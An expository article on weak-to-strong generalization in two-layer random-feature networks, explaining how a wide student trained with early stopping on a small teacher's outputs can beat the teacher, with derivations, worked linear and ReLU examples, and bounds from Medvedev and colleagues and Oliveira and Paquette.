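# Weak-to-strong gains in random-feature networks trained with early stopping

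## The teacher, the student and the measure of gain

Weak-to-strong generalization happens when a stronger machine-learning model, the student, is trained only on the outputs of a weaker one, the teacher, and ends up more accurate than the teacher. This seems odd, since training pushes the student towards the teacher's answers whether or not they are right. The name comes from work on large language models, but since 2025 researchers have also proved the effect for a much simpler model, a two-layer neural network whose first layer is random and never changes. In this setting the student's only advantage is its size, and it beats the teacher only if its training stops early enough.

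### The question in its original form

Companies steer chatbots largely by having people compare answers, then training the models further to give the kind people prefer. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked what happens to this method when models become more capable than the people judging them. For example, if an assistant wrote a million lines of complicated code, no rater could check whether the code was safe or even did what the user asked. Nobody could test this directly in 2023, so the OpenAI group used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

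They took a small language model pretrained on a large body of text and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it a little further, on correct labels for a single task. This model then labelled a fresh set of examples, and they fine-tuned a large model on only those labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave them a ceiling for the score it could have reached with a perfect teacher. Later work has kept this pipeline, as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes.

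GPT-4 fine-tuned on the labels of a "GPT-2-level" model typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher's score and the ceiling on 22 language benchmarks, all recast as two-way classification. Students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. The "GPT-2-level" teacher was a small model with GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, not the GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2019, although later papers often write as if it were.

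Burns and colleagues hoped that pretraining would let a strong student outperform its weak teacher. A model that can write complicated code presumably also represents whether the code follows the instructions, so weak labels only have to draw out what is already there. But they argued that with infinite training data, simply fitting the weak labels should lead the student to imitate the teacher perfectly, with no gain.

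### Why theorists wanted a student that is merely bigger

GPT-4 differs from its teacher in too many ways to be a clean test case. A student might outperform its teacher because it searches further ahead, as a game-playing program can, or because it knows something the teacher does not. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, give the example of a Chinese-speaking student being taught to pronounce Chinese colleagues' names by a teacher who speaks no Chinese. Such differences in knowledge come up constantly in experiments on pretrained models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) asks how a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a student with 75%, and examines complementary knowledge as an explanation.

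*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases a theory on such differences. In its model, the teacher and the student each have a small set of pretrained features, and the teacher has noise from its limited labelled data. The student inherits that noise in full only along the feature directions that the two models share. Along the teacher's other directions, the noise shrinks to a fraction d_s/N of its size, where d_s is the number of the student's feature directions and N is the number of examples the teacher labelled. The paper gives the example of a teacher that identifies a car's brand from the design of the body and a student that uses the logo. The teacher's mistakes about bodywork act like random noise for the student.

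That mechanism works, but it needs two models with different features. Medvedev and colleagues asked whether a student can beat its teacher just by having more units, without better pretraining or a more specialised bias. They studied this question in random-feature networks, and Oliveira and Paquette (2026) adopted the same setup in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*. They justify the choice by noting that strength in such a network has one clear meaning, its width, and that the errors of teacher and student have explicit formulas. They add that these networks, though simple, show some of the behaviour of deep ones, which has made them a standard stand-in.

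The setup leaves out pretraining, which Burns and colleagues expected to matter most. A proof in this setup can show that size is enough to produce weak-to-strong gains, but not that size produced them in GPT-4. However, as *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes, Burns and colleagues also found gains when they trained only a linear layer on top of the strong model's fixed representations. A random-feature network likewise has a trainable linear layer on top of fixed features.

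### The network and its two rounds of training

A random-feature network with M units computes

f(x) = w_1 σ(⟨u_1, x⟩) + … + w_M σ(⟨u_M, x⟩).

Here x is an input with d coordinates, ⟨u, x⟩ is the dot product, and σ is the activation, a fixed function that each unit applies to this product. The first-layer vectors u_1, …, u_M are drawn at random and stay fixed; training changes only the output weights w_1, …, w_M. Rahimi and Recht introduced such models in 2007 as a substitute for kernel methods that needs less computation. Because f is linear in the output weights, fitting it amounts to linear regression on M random features. The random draw determines the M-dimensional linear space of functions that the network can express.

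The true target is f∗. The error of a predictor f is its squared population loss, the average of (f(x) − f∗(x))² over the whole distribution of inputs. The target has mean square 1, so a predictor that always outputs zero has an error of 1, and an error of 0.25 is a quarter of that. L_TE is the teacher's error and L_ST is the student's. Both are measured against f∗, although only the teacher is trained on it.

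The teacher has M units, and its weights minimise the population loss. It is therefore the point in its M-dimensional space nearest to f∗, and L_TE is the squared distance between them. This idealisation amounts to perfect training on unlimited correct labels, and its purpose is to make the shortage of units the only source of error. The mechanism of Dong and colleagues depends on label noise, so it cannot operate here.

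The student is a network of the same kind with M_ST units, where M_ST is far larger than M. Its first layer comes from a fresh draw from the same distribution. Its output weights start at zero and then follow gradient descent on the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, each time on a new input that the teacher has labelled. Since teacher-labelled inputs cost nothing in this setting, the student can take as many steps as it likes, each as small as it likes. In the limit of infinitely small steps the path becomes a smooth curve, known as gradient flow:

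dw_j/dt = −(1/(2M_ST)) · ∂/∂w_j E[(f_student(x) − f_teacher(x))²].

The constant in front only sets the unit of time. Training stops at some time T, and L_ST is the student's error at that time. The setup does not fix T, and much of the theory concerns how to choose it.

At t = 0 the student predicts zero everywhere and has error 1. If training never stops, the student converges to the teacher's function, which it has more than enough units to express, so its error converges to the teacher's error, L_TE. This is the perfect imitation that Burns and colleagues predicted for infinite data. Any gain over the teacher must therefore occur at an intermediate stopping time.

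A further idealisation lets M_ST go to infinity. The student's random draw then averages out, so the teacher is the only source of randomness in the student's path. Medvedev and colleagues state that their infinite-width results carry over to students of finite but sufficient width, and their simulations of one model used students with 16,384 units and teachers with 16 to 256. Oliveira and Paquette expect the same of their formulas but leave the required width to future work.

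### Linear units: each input coordinate at its own speed

The simpler of the two concrete models uses the linear activation σ(z) = z. The first-layer vectors u are standard Gaussian, and the inputs are Gaussian with independent coordinates x_1, …, x_d that have unequal variances ψ_1 ≥ ψ_2 ≥ … ≥ ψ_d. The target is a linear function of the first few coordinates, which have the largest variances. Every network in this model is also a linear function of x, but a teacher with M < d units can represent only linear functions whose coefficient vectors are linear combinations of its M random vectors u.

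Medvedev and colleagues suggest treating x as the output of lower layers that have already turned a raw input into a representation with some strong directions and many faint ones. On this reading, the setup is more interesting than its simplicity may suggest.

To follow the student one needs its kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs look to an infinitely wide network:

K(x, y) = E_u[σ(⟨u, x⟩) σ(⟨u, y⟩)].

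It is the product of one unit's outputs on x and on y, averaged over all possible first-layer vectors u. Under gradient flow the student's prediction at x moves in response to its disagreement with the teacher at every other input y, and K(x, y) is the weight that each disagreement carries:

d f_t(x)/dt = −E_y[K(x, y)(f_t(y) − f_teacher(y))].

With linear units the average over u gives K(x, y) = ⟨x, y⟩ = x_1y_1 + … + x_dy_d. Suppose the teacher's function has coefficient a_i on coordinate x_i and the student's has b_i(t). Putting the kernel into the equation and averaging over y, every cross term vanishes because different coordinates are independent, and what remains is one small equation per coordinate:

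db_i/dt = −ψ_i (b_i − a_i), so b_i(t) = (1 − e^(−ψ_i t)) a_i.

Each student coefficient moves independently from zero towards the teacher's value, at a rate equal to the variance of its coordinate. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of the teacher's coefficient on a coordinate with variance 1, but only about 5% on a coordinate with variance 0.01.

The same thing happens for any activation once the right directions replace the coordinates. These are the kernel's eigenfunctions e_1, e_2, …, functions that the kernel only rescales: averaging K(x, y)e_k(y) over y returns λ_k e_k(x). They are orthonormal, which means that the average of e_j(x)e_k(x) over inputs is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. The numbers λ_1 ≥ λ_2 ≥ … are the eigenvalues. Writing ⟨f, g⟩ for the average of f(x)g(x), the student at time t is

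f_t = Σ_k (1 − e^(−λ_k t)) ⟨f_teacher, e_k⟩ e_k.

In the linear model, e_i = x_i/√ψ_i, the coordinate rescaled to variance 1, and λ_i = ψ_i. Each eigenvalue is the rate at which the student learns the corresponding direction, so after time t the student has almost fully learned the directions for which λ_k t is large and barely learned those for which it is small.

### ReLU units on a sphere

The second model is closer to a typical neural network. It uses the ReLU activation, σ(z) = max(z, 0), and draws both the inputs and the first-layer vectors uniformly from the unit sphere in d dimensions. Because this distribution is unchanged by rotation, the kernel depends only on the angle between x and y, and its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics.

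Spherical harmonics are the analogue on a sphere of sines and cosines on a circle. They come in degrees ℓ = 0, 1, 2, …, and those of higher degree oscillate more. The single harmonic of degree 0 is a constant, those of degree 1 are the linear functions of x, and those of degree 2 are quadratic expressions such as x_1x_2 or x_1² − x_2². The number of independent harmonics of degree ℓ, N_ℓ, grows like d^ℓ. With d = 32, there are 32 of degree 1, 527 of degree 2 and 51,832 of degree 4.

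All harmonics of degree ℓ share the eigenvalue σ_ℓ², where σ_ℓ is the degree-ℓ coefficient in the ReLU's harmonic expansion. For fixed ℓ, this eigenvalue shrinks like d^−(ℓ+1) as the dimension d grows, so in high dimension the student learns the teacher's function one degree at a time, with long gaps between degrees. For d = 32, the exact expressions imply that the student learns linear functions about 53 times faster than quadratic ones.

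The ReLU equals z/2 + |z|/2, the sum of a linear part and an even part, so it contains no odd harmonics above degree 1. A network of this kind can't express a cubic harmonic at any width, which is why Medvedev and colleagues restrict the target to a linear function plus an even polynomial. For a target that consists of harmonics of a single degree, ℓ0 denotes that degree.

With linear units, the researcher chooses the variances and can place a gap between fast and slow directions wherever it helps the proof. With ReLU units, the activation and the sphere determine the gaps, so a gain is harder to dismiss as an artefact of the design. However, some of the ReLU results rest on an unproved assumption about how ReLU features behave. The linear model needs no such assumption because it is Gaussian from the start.

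### Performance gap recovered

To express how much of the ceiling a student reaches, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling score − teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is one half. A value of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 that weak labels served as well as true ones. Medvedev and colleagues carry the definition over to errors. With L_ceil for the error that the student could have reached on true labels,

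PGR = (L_TE − L_ST) / (L_TE − L_ceil) ≥ (L_TE − L_ST) / L_TE = 1 − L_ST/L_TE.

The inequality holds whenever the student beats its teacher. An error cannot be negative, so replacing L_ceil with zero can only enlarge the denominator and shrink the fraction. The two sides are equal when L_ceil = 0. This is the case for an infinitely wide student here, because it would converge to f∗ if trained on true labels without early stopping, provided that f∗ contains only harmonics or coordinates with a positive eigenvalue. Medvedev and colleagues do not analyse the ceiling, since a lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on the PGR, whatever the ceiling is.

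These numbers should be compared cautiously with those from language models. If "error" means the share of wrong answers, PGR is the same whether it is calculated from errors or accuracies. With squared loss, the formula has the same form but measures a different quantity, so a PGR of 0.9 in a regression model isn't equivalent to a PGR of 0.9 on a benchmark.

Another weakness of PGR, more important for the theory, is that it depends only on the ratio L_ST/L_TE. It therefore tends to 1 whenever the student's error vanishes even slightly faster than the teacher's. The table illustrates this with three made-up relations between the two errors.

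| Teacher's error L_TE | PGR if L_ST = L_TE / ln(1/L_TE) | PGR if L_ST = L_TE^1.5 | PGR if L_ST = L_TE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.95 | 0.9999 | 0.99999999 |

The PGR approaches 1 in all three columns, but in the last row the student's error is about 18 times smaller than the teacher's under the first relation and a hundred million times smaller under the third. A single PGR value is also not enough to identify the relation, since 0.99 appears in two columns. Medvedev and colleagues therefore look for the exponent p in L_ST ≈ L_TE^p, and prove values of p up to 2.

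Weak-to-strong generalization ordinarily means that a student has a lower error than its teacher. Oliveira and Paquette use the term only when L_ST/L_TE falls as a power of the input dimension d. Where they find no weak-to-strong generalization, the student's error may therefore still be lower than its teacher's by a constant factor.

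## What a small teacher gets wrong

The teacher has too few units to fit the target exactly, so its output is a scaled-down copy of the target plus an unrelated function.

### The best fit is a projection

Write g_1, …, g_M for the functions that the teacher's units compute, so that g_j(x) = σ(⟨u_j, x⟩) and the teacher is w_1g_1 + … + w_Mg_M. At the weights with the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to every weight is zero, which gives M equations:

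⟨g_j, f_teacher − f∗⟩ = 0 for j = 1, …, M.

The difference f∗ − f_teacher is therefore orthogonal to every unit, and so to every function the teacher can express. This means f_teacher is the orthogonal projection of f∗ onto the span of the units. Let Q be this projection, so f_teacher = Qf∗.

The smallest possible example has two independent inputs, x_1 and x_2, both with variance 1. The target is x_1, and the teacher has a single unit that computes x_1 + x_2, so it can raise its coefficient on x_1 only by raising the one on x_2 equally. With weight w on this unit, the loss is (1 − w)² + w², which is lowest at w = 1/2. The fitted teacher is x_1/2 + x_2/2, which contains half of the signal and an equal amount of the irrelevant input x_2.

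Every teacher fitted in this way makes the same two errors. Let the energy of a function f be its mean square, ‖f‖². The leftover is orthogonal to f_teacher, so Pythagoras' theorem gives ‖f_teacher‖² = 1 − L_TE. Orthogonality also gives ⟨f_teacher, f∗⟩ = ‖f_teacher‖², so the teacher's coefficient on the target is 1 − L_TE as well. The teacher can then be written as

f_teacher = (1 − L_TE) f∗ + spill,

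where the spill is orthogonal to f∗. The missing part of the signal contributes L_TE² to the error. The energy of the spill is whatever remains of the teacher's energy, (1 − L_TE) − (1 − L_TE)² = L_TE(1 − L_TE). The two contributions add up to L_TE. If something removed all of the spill and left the signal alone, the error would fall from L_TE to exactly L_TE².

The spill, which Medvedev and colleagues call noise, varies with the random draw of the first layer and doesn't come from randomness in the labels. Once that layer is drawn, the spill is a fixed function of x, and neither more data nor longer training would remove it.

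### The linear case in full

Suppose the units are linear and the target is f∗ = x_1, where x_1 has variance 1. The target does not use the other d − 1 coordinates, which we call spare. Each has the same small variance ψ, and their total variance is (d − 1)ψ = rM, where M is the number of teacher units. The spare variance per teacher unit, r, determines the size of L_TE.

Let s_j be the first coordinate of the random vector u_j. Unit j then computes s_jx_1 plus a random mixture of the spare coordinates. For output weights w, the teacher's coefficient on x_1 is c = w_1s_1 + … + w_Ms_M, and its coefficient on a spare coordinate x_i is the sum of w_ju_ji over the units. This second sum is a Gaussian number with variance |w|² = w_1² + … + w_M², as long as the weights are not tuned to the spare coordinates. Over thousands of spare coordinates the randomness averages out, and their total energy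 is close to (d − 1)ψ|w|² = rM|w|². The loss is therefore approximately

(1 − c)² + rM|w|².

For a given c, the smallest |w|² comes from weights proportional to s_1, …, s_M, and it equals c²/(s_1² + … + s_M²). The denominator is a sum of M squared standard Gaussians, so it is close to M. Substituting leaves a function of a single number:

L(c) ≈ (1 − c)² + rc².

The first term is the signal error and the second is the spill. A teacher with the full signal, c = 1, would have a spill of r. The loss is lowest at c = 1/(1 + r), where

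- the signal error is r²/(1 + r)²,
- the spill is r/(1 + r)²,
- and L_TE is r/(1 + r).

With 10,000 spare directions of variance 0.005, the total spare variance is 50, so a teacher with M = 200 units has r = 50/200 = 0.25. In any single unit, the signal has a variance of about 1, against 50 for the spare directions. Summing the units with weights s_j makes the signal parts add up, while the spare parts partly cancel. The sum has a coefficient of about 200 on x_1 and a spare variance of about 200 × 50 = 10,000. Dividing by 200 brings the coefficient to about 1 and the spare variance to about 10,000/40,000 = 0.25, which is r.

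At c = 1 the error would be 0.25. The fitted teacher lowers it to L_TE = 0.20 by scaling everything down to c = 0.8, which leaves a signal error of 0.04 and a spill of 0.16. Removing the spill would leave 0.04, the square of 0.20. The spill is spread thinly over the spare coordinates. A typical one has a coefficient of about 0.06, compared with 0.8 on x_1, and makes up one ten-thousandth of the spill.

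The balance between the two errors changes with r:

| r | Coefficient on x_1 | Signal error | Spill | L_TE | Spill as share of L_TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 20% |

Spill accounts for almost all of a good teacher's error, but a poor teacher's error is mostly missing signal. Removing the spill would cut the good teacher's error by a factor of 100 but would only reduce the poor teacher's from 0.80 to 0.64.

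These formulas are approximations for large M and d. With 200 units, the sum of the s_j² typically differs from 200 by about 10%, which changes L_TE by about 0.016 from one draw to the next. The fitted weights also depend slightly on the spare coordinates, contrary to the assumption above. A more exact formula that Oliveira and Paquette use gives an L_TE of 0.197 instead of 0.20. The split into L_TE² and L_TE(1 − L_TE) is exact for every draw, so only the value of L_TE is approximate.

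The example belongs to a family that Medvedev and colleagues constructed, with M = √((d − 1)/r) and ψ = √(r/(d − 1)). The teacher and the problem grow together while r stays fixed. Medvedev and colleagues prove that once d is large enough for the chosen r, the teacher's error is above 0.98·r/(1 + r) with probability at least 0.99, so the error doesn't vanish as the teacher grows.

### Where the teacher's M dimensions go

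The spill varies randomly from teacher to teacher, while the shrinkage is systematic. If two teachers with independent first layers each fit x_1 in the example, both have a coefficient of about 0.8, but their spills are unrelated. Averaging their outputs halves the energy of the spill and leaves the shrinkage unchanged, so the error is 0.04 from shrinkage plus 0.08 from spill, or 0.12. A single teacher with 400 units would reach about 0.11.

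Jacot, Simsek and colleagues studied this kind of shrinkage in *Implicit Regularization of Random Feature Models* (2020), before anyone worked on weak-to-strong generalization. They fitted random-feature models to a fixed set of training points with a ridge penalty, which penalizes large weights. They proved that the average prediction over draws of the features is close to that of the full kernel method with a larger penalty. This effective penalty grows as the number of features falls, and a larger penalty shrinks the predictions. The extra shrinkage disappears when there is no ridge penalty and there are at least as many features as training points. A teacher fitted to the whole population always has fewer features than training points, since it has finitely many units and unlimited data.

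For a teacher fitted to the population, Oliveira and Paquette calculate that the average teacher keeps a share λ_k/(λ_k + ν) of the target's component along eigenfunction e_k, where λ_k is the eigenvalue and ν is the same for every direction. The shares add up to M because the teacher projects the target onto an M-dimensional space, and this determines ν.

In the linear example, ν is about 0.246. Of the teacher's 200 dimensions, x_1 gets 0.8 and the 10,000 spare directions split the other 199.2, at about 0.02 each. Nearly all of the teacher's capacity therefore goes to directions that don't affect the target.

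The same waste occurs with ReLU units on a sphere, with spherical harmonics in place of coordinates. Suppose d = 32, M = 256 and the target is linear. Assuming Oliveira and Paquette's formula holds for ReLU features, linear functions take up about 31 of the 256 dimensions, the constant takes up 1, quadratic harmonics about 187, and harmonics of degree 4 and above the remaining 37. The teacher's error is about 0.03, nearly all of it in the quadratic and higher-degree harmonics.

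### A guaranteed minimum outside the first S eigenfunctions

When the target combines several eigenfunctions, it is more useful to define the spill as the part of the teacher's output outside the first S eigenfunctions, for some cutoff S, than as the part orthogonal to f∗. The student learns directions in decreasing order of eigenvalue, so early stopping can only hold back those with small eigenvalues.

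To measure this, Medvedev and colleagues define two M × M matrices of inner products between the teacher's units, known as Gram matrices. The first, A_S, uses only the parts of the units inside the first S eigenfunctions, and the second, B_S, uses only the parts outside:

A_S[i, j] = Σ_{k ≤ S} ⟨g_i, e_k⟩⟨g_j, e_k⟩ and B_S[i, j] = Σ_{k > S} ⟨g_i, e_k⟩⟨g_j, e_k⟩.

If the teacher combines its units with weights w, the result has energy wᵀA_Sw inside the first S eigenfunctions and wᵀB_Sw outside. The teacher-student feature alignment is

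κ_S = 1 / (1 + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of (√A_S)⁺ B_S (√A_S)⁺.

The superscript + marks the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions where it is not zero. The eigenvalue λ_max is the largest ratio of outside to inside energy, wᵀB_Sw / wᵀA_Sw, among weight vectors w in the column space of A_S. In the linear example with S = 1, this column space contains only the multiples of (s_1, …, s_M), for which the ratio is r = 0.25. Therefore κ_1 = 1/1.25 = 0.8.

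Let P be the projection onto the span of the first S eigenfunctions, and Q the projection onto the teacher's span. The operator QPQ takes a function the teacher can express, removes its components outside the first S eigenfunctions, and projects the result back onto the teacher's span. Its eigenvalues on the teacher's span are the squared cosines of the angles between the two spaces, so they lie between 0 and 1. A function with eigenvalue 1 lies in both spaces.

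Medvedev and colleagues identify κ_S with the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of QPQ, but their formula can give a smaller number. For example, a teacher whose two units compute e_1 and e_1 + e_2 can express e_1 perfectly, so for S = 1 the eigenvalue is 1, while the formula gives 0.8. The formula never exceeds the eigenvalue, so it is still a valid lower bound.

The guarantee is that at least κ_S·L_TE of the energy of the teacher's output lies outside the first S eigenfunctions. It requires two conditions:

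1. The target lies entirely within the first K eigenfunctions, all with non-zero eigenvalues, and S is at least K.
2. The teacher has enough independent features. After deleting everything outside the first S eigenfunctions, its units must still span all S of those directions, so M must be at least S.

Medvedev and colleagues state the second condition only for the first K directions, which is not enough when S is larger than K. For example, suppose a single unit computes e_1 + e_2, the target is e_1, and S = 2. The teacher is then (e_1 + e_2)/2, and its error is 1/2. It has no energy outside the first two eigenfunctions, but κ_2 = 1, so the guarantee would imply an energy of at least 1/2 there.

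Random features meet the corrected condition almost surely when M ≥ S and the first S eigenvalues are non-zero. This can still require a large teacher. With ReLU units and d = 32, the teacher needs 33 units for a linear target, because the constant function comes first in the list, and 560 for a quadratic target.

### The proof

Since the teacher's units cover all S directions, some function h in the teacher's span agrees with the target inside the first S eigenfunctions, so Ph = f∗. Outside them, h can be anything. Write R for QPQ. Because h is in the teacher's span, Qh = h, and the teacher is

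f_teacher = Qf∗ = QPh = QPQh = Rh.

The teacher's error is the target's energy minus the teacher's. The target's energy is ‖Ph‖² = ⟨h, Rh⟩, and the teacher's is ‖Rh‖² = ⟨h, R²h⟩, so

L_TE = ⟨h, (R − R²)h⟩.

The energy outside the first S eigenfunctions is the teacher's total energy minus the part inside. The part inside is ‖PRh‖² = ⟨h, RPRh⟩. Writing out RPR gives QPQPQPQ, which is R³. The outside energy is therefore

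⟨h, (R² − R³)h⟩.

Let ρ_1, ρ_2, … be the non-zero eigenvalues of R, and let h_i be the component of h along the i-th eigenvector. The two quantities become

L_TE = Σ_i ρ_i(1 − ρ_i)h_i² and outside energy = Σ_i ρ_i · ρ_i(1 − ρ_i)h_i².

Each term of the second sum is ρ_i times the matching term of the first. No term is negative and every ρ_i is at least κ_S, so the outside energy is at least κ_S·L_TE. This argument doesn't use randomness, so it holds for any teacher features, including pretrained or hand-picked ones.

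The proof also shows how much of the teacher's error would remain after removing everything outside the first S eigenfunctions. The target has energy ρ_ih_i² in the direction corresponding to the i-th eigenvector, and these energies add up to 1. L_TE is the average of 1 − ρ_i weighted by these energies, and the error inside the first S eigenfunctions is the average of (1 − ρ_i)² with the same weights. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so the inside error is at least L_TE². By the guarantee, it is at most (1 − κ_S)L_TE.

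For example, suppose the target's energy is split evenly between two directions with ρ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5. The teacher's error is 0.30, of which 0.17 lies outside, above the guaranteed minimum of 0.15, and 0.13 lies inside. The inside error is above L_TE² = 0.09 because the teacher captures one direction much better than the other. The linear example has only one direction, with ρ = 0.8, so the guarantee holds with equality and the inside error is exactly L_TE².

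### The cutoff matters

κ_S describes the worst direction among the first S, even if the target does not use that direction. In the linear example, moving the cutoff from S = 1 to S = 2 brings one of the 10,000 spare coordinates inside. The teacher's actual spill outside the cutoff hardly changes, and it is still about 80% of the teacher's error. But the teacher captures a spare coordinate with a share of only about 0.02, so κ drops from 0.8 to about 0.02 and the guarantee becomes nearly worthless.

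Medvedev and colleagues therefore leave S free and choose the value that gives the best bound. A good cutoff includes only directions that the teacher captures well, and it comes just before a large drop in the eigenvalues, so that a student can learn the directions inside the cutoff long before those outside it. For random features, κ_S is random, and they bound it with high probability.

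## Proved gains for linear and ReLU networks

A student that stops at the right moment has learned the directions before the cutoff and very little of the spill beyond it. Medvedev and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error at any stopping time T. It covers every target that lies within the first K eigenfunctions, and every teacher that satisfies the conditions behind κ_S, the guaranteed share of the teacher's error outside the first S eigenfunctions:

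L_ST ≤ (1 − (1 − λ_{S+1}²T²) κ_S) · L_TE + [e^(−λ_K T) / (2 − e^(−λ_K T))] · ‖f∗‖².

The inequality holds for every cutoff S ≥ K, so the S with the smallest right-hand side gives the best bound.

### The two terms

The first term is the part of the teacher's error that the student may inherit. The student would inherit at most a share 1 − κ_S if it learned nothing beyond the cutoff, but it does learn a little. The fastest direction beyond the cutoff has eigenvalue λ_{S+1}, so by time T the student has learned at most a fraction λ_{S+1}T of the teacher's coefficient in any direction there. This fraction is squared because errors are measured in energy.

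The second term arises because training stops early. The slowest direction that the target may use has eigenvalue λ_K, and e^(−λ_K T) is the fraction of the teacher's coefficient in that direction that the student has not yet learned. When this fraction is small, the second term is roughly half of it, since ‖f∗‖² = 1.

Longer training shrinks the second term and increases the first. Both can be small at the same T only if λ_K is much larger than λ_{S+1}.

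The linear example with 200 teacher units and 10,000 spare coordinates of variance 0.005 shows how tight the bound is. In this example, K = S = 1, λ_1 = 1, λ_2 = 0.005, κ_1 = 0.8 and L_TE = 0.20. The student learns x_1 at rate 1 and each spare coordinate at rate 0.005, so its error is approximately

(1 − 0.8(1 − e^(−T)))² + 0.16(1 − e^(−0.005T))².

The first term comes from the signal that the student lacks, and the second is the spill that it has copied. The table compares this error with the bound.

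| Stopping time T | Student's error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.244 | 0.265 |
| 5 | 0.0423 | 0.0435 |
| 10 | 0.0404 | 0.0404 |
| 100 | 0.0648 | 0.0800 |
| 1,000 | 0.198 | 4.04 |

At T = 1 the student is worse than its teacher because it has learned only 63% of the teacher's signal. It overtakes the teacher at about T = 1.2, and by T = 10 its error is close to the best possible value, 0.04. After that it slowly copies the spill. The bound stays close to the error until λ_2T is no longer small, and it is not useful beyond T = 200.

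### The proof in three cases

Let a_k be the teacher's coefficient on eigenfunction e_k and b_k the target's. Let q_k = e^(−λ_k T) be the fraction of a_k that the student has not yet learned. The student's coefficient is (1 − q_k)a_k, so its error is the sum of ((1 − q_k)a_k − b_k)² over all k. The proof bounds the terms differently for different ranges of k.

**Directions the target may use (k ≤ K).** Here the student's shortfall has two sources, which become visible after rewriting:

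(1 − q)a − b = (1 − q)(a − b) − qb.

The first part is the teacher's own error, slightly shrunk. The second is signal that the student has not had time to learn. The two can add up, since the teacher usually underestimates the signal and early stopping makes the student underestimate it further. In the example the teacher has a coefficient of 0.8 instead of 1, and the student at T = 5 has 0.795. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality handles the overlap. Because (1 − q)² + q(2 − q) = 1, it gives

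((1 − q)(a − b) − qb)² ≤ (a − b)² + [q/(2 − q)] b².

The fraction q/(2 − q) grows with q, and q is largest for the slowest direction, k = K. Summing over these directions gives the teacher's error in them plus the second term of the bound.

The target has no component in the directions between its own and the cutoff (K < k ≤ S), so anything the student learns there is error. The student never learns more than the teacher's coefficient a_k, so its error is at most a_k², the same as the teacher's. The bound includes no gain in these directions, although a real student would have one.

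In each direction beyond the cutoff (k > S), the student's coefficient is at most λ_{S+1}T times the teacher's, because 1 − e^(−z) ≤ z, and the student's error is at most λ_{S+1}²T² a_k².

In total, the student's error is at most the teacher's error, minus (1 − λ_{S+1}²T²) times the teacher's energy beyond the cutoff, plus the second term. That energy is at least κ_S·L_TE, which gives the bound. If λ_{S+1}T is greater than 1, this last step fails, but the bound still holds because its first term then exceeds L_TE, and the student's error is never more than L_TE plus the second term.

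The October 2025 text of the paper squares the tail eigenvalue in the general theorem but uses its first power in some of the results for linear networks. The calculation above gives the square. The eigenvalue is below 1 in those linear-network results, so the first-power inequality is still true, though weaker.

Unlike most earlier theory, the proof does not limit what the student can express. Charikar and colleagues (2024) showed that a student too limited to reproduce its teacher's function can beat the teacher, by an amount that depends on how badly it fits the teacher's labels. Medvedev and colleagues object that such a student may not be stronger at all and may only have a different bias. Their own student can reproduce the teacher exactly. Stopping at T also restricts the student, which weakens this contrast a little. But it limits training time rather than network size, so it does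 not undermine the claim that a bigger network can be better.

### Why κ_S comes close to 1

The bound is useful only if κ_S is large, and κ_S depends on the random draw of the teacher's first layer.

The component of unit j along eigenfunction e_k is √λ_k · z_jk, where z_jk is random with mean square 1. For linear units, the z_jk are independent standard Gaussians. For ReLU units on the sphere, z_jk is, up to sign, the value of the harmonic e_k at the first-layer vector u_j. For each k, the vector z_k contains the M values z_jk.

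The squared length of z_k is a sum of M independent terms with mean 1, so it is close to M. The dot product of two different vectors z_j and z_k is a sum of M terms with mean 0, which typically comes to about √M. If M is much larger than S, then the vectors z_1, …, z_S are nearly orthogonal. Take a weight vector w of length 1 in their span. Its energy inside the first S eigenfunctions is at least about λ_S M. Its energy outside is the sum of λ_k(w·z_k)² over all k > S, and since each (w·z_k)² averages about 1, this comes to about

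τ_S = λ_{S+1} + λ_{S+2} + …

The ratio of outside to inside energy is therefore at most about τ_S/(λ_S M), and

κ_S ≈ 1 / (1 + τ_S/(λ_S M)).

In the example, τ_1 = 50, λ_1 = 1 and M = 200, which gives 0.8 again. The ratio shrinks as M grows, so κ_S is closer to 1 for a larger teacher.

Making this rigorous requires concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a sum of many independent random terms lands far from its mean. These bounds must hold for all weight vectors in an S-dimensional space at once, so M must exceed S by some margin. The ReLU case is harder than the linear one because different harmonics at the same random point u_j are uncorrelated but not independent, so knowing the first S of them gives some information about the rest.

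### Linear units: a quadratic gain

For linear units, Medvedev and colleagues use a teacher with M = (d − K)^(2/3) units. They give K coordinates variance 1 and the other d − K coordinates variance 1/M, and the target is a linear function of the K coordinates of variance 1. They prove that, with probability at least 0.99, the student's error is at most of order K·L_TE², up to logarithmic factors. The theorem requires d − K to be at least a constant times K³ and the student to stop training at a time T of order log M.

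The square comes from the general bound with S = K. The spare variances add up to (d − K)^(1/3) = √M, so the ratio τ_K/(λ_K M) is 1/√M and κ_K is about 1 − 1/√M. The teacher's error L_TE is also about 1/√M, so the first term of the bound, about (1/√M)·L_TE, is about L_TE². The part of the spill that the student learns adds a relative (log M/M)², far less than 1/√M. The second term is about 1/(2M) at T = log M, the same order as L_TE², and is negligible at T = 2 log M.

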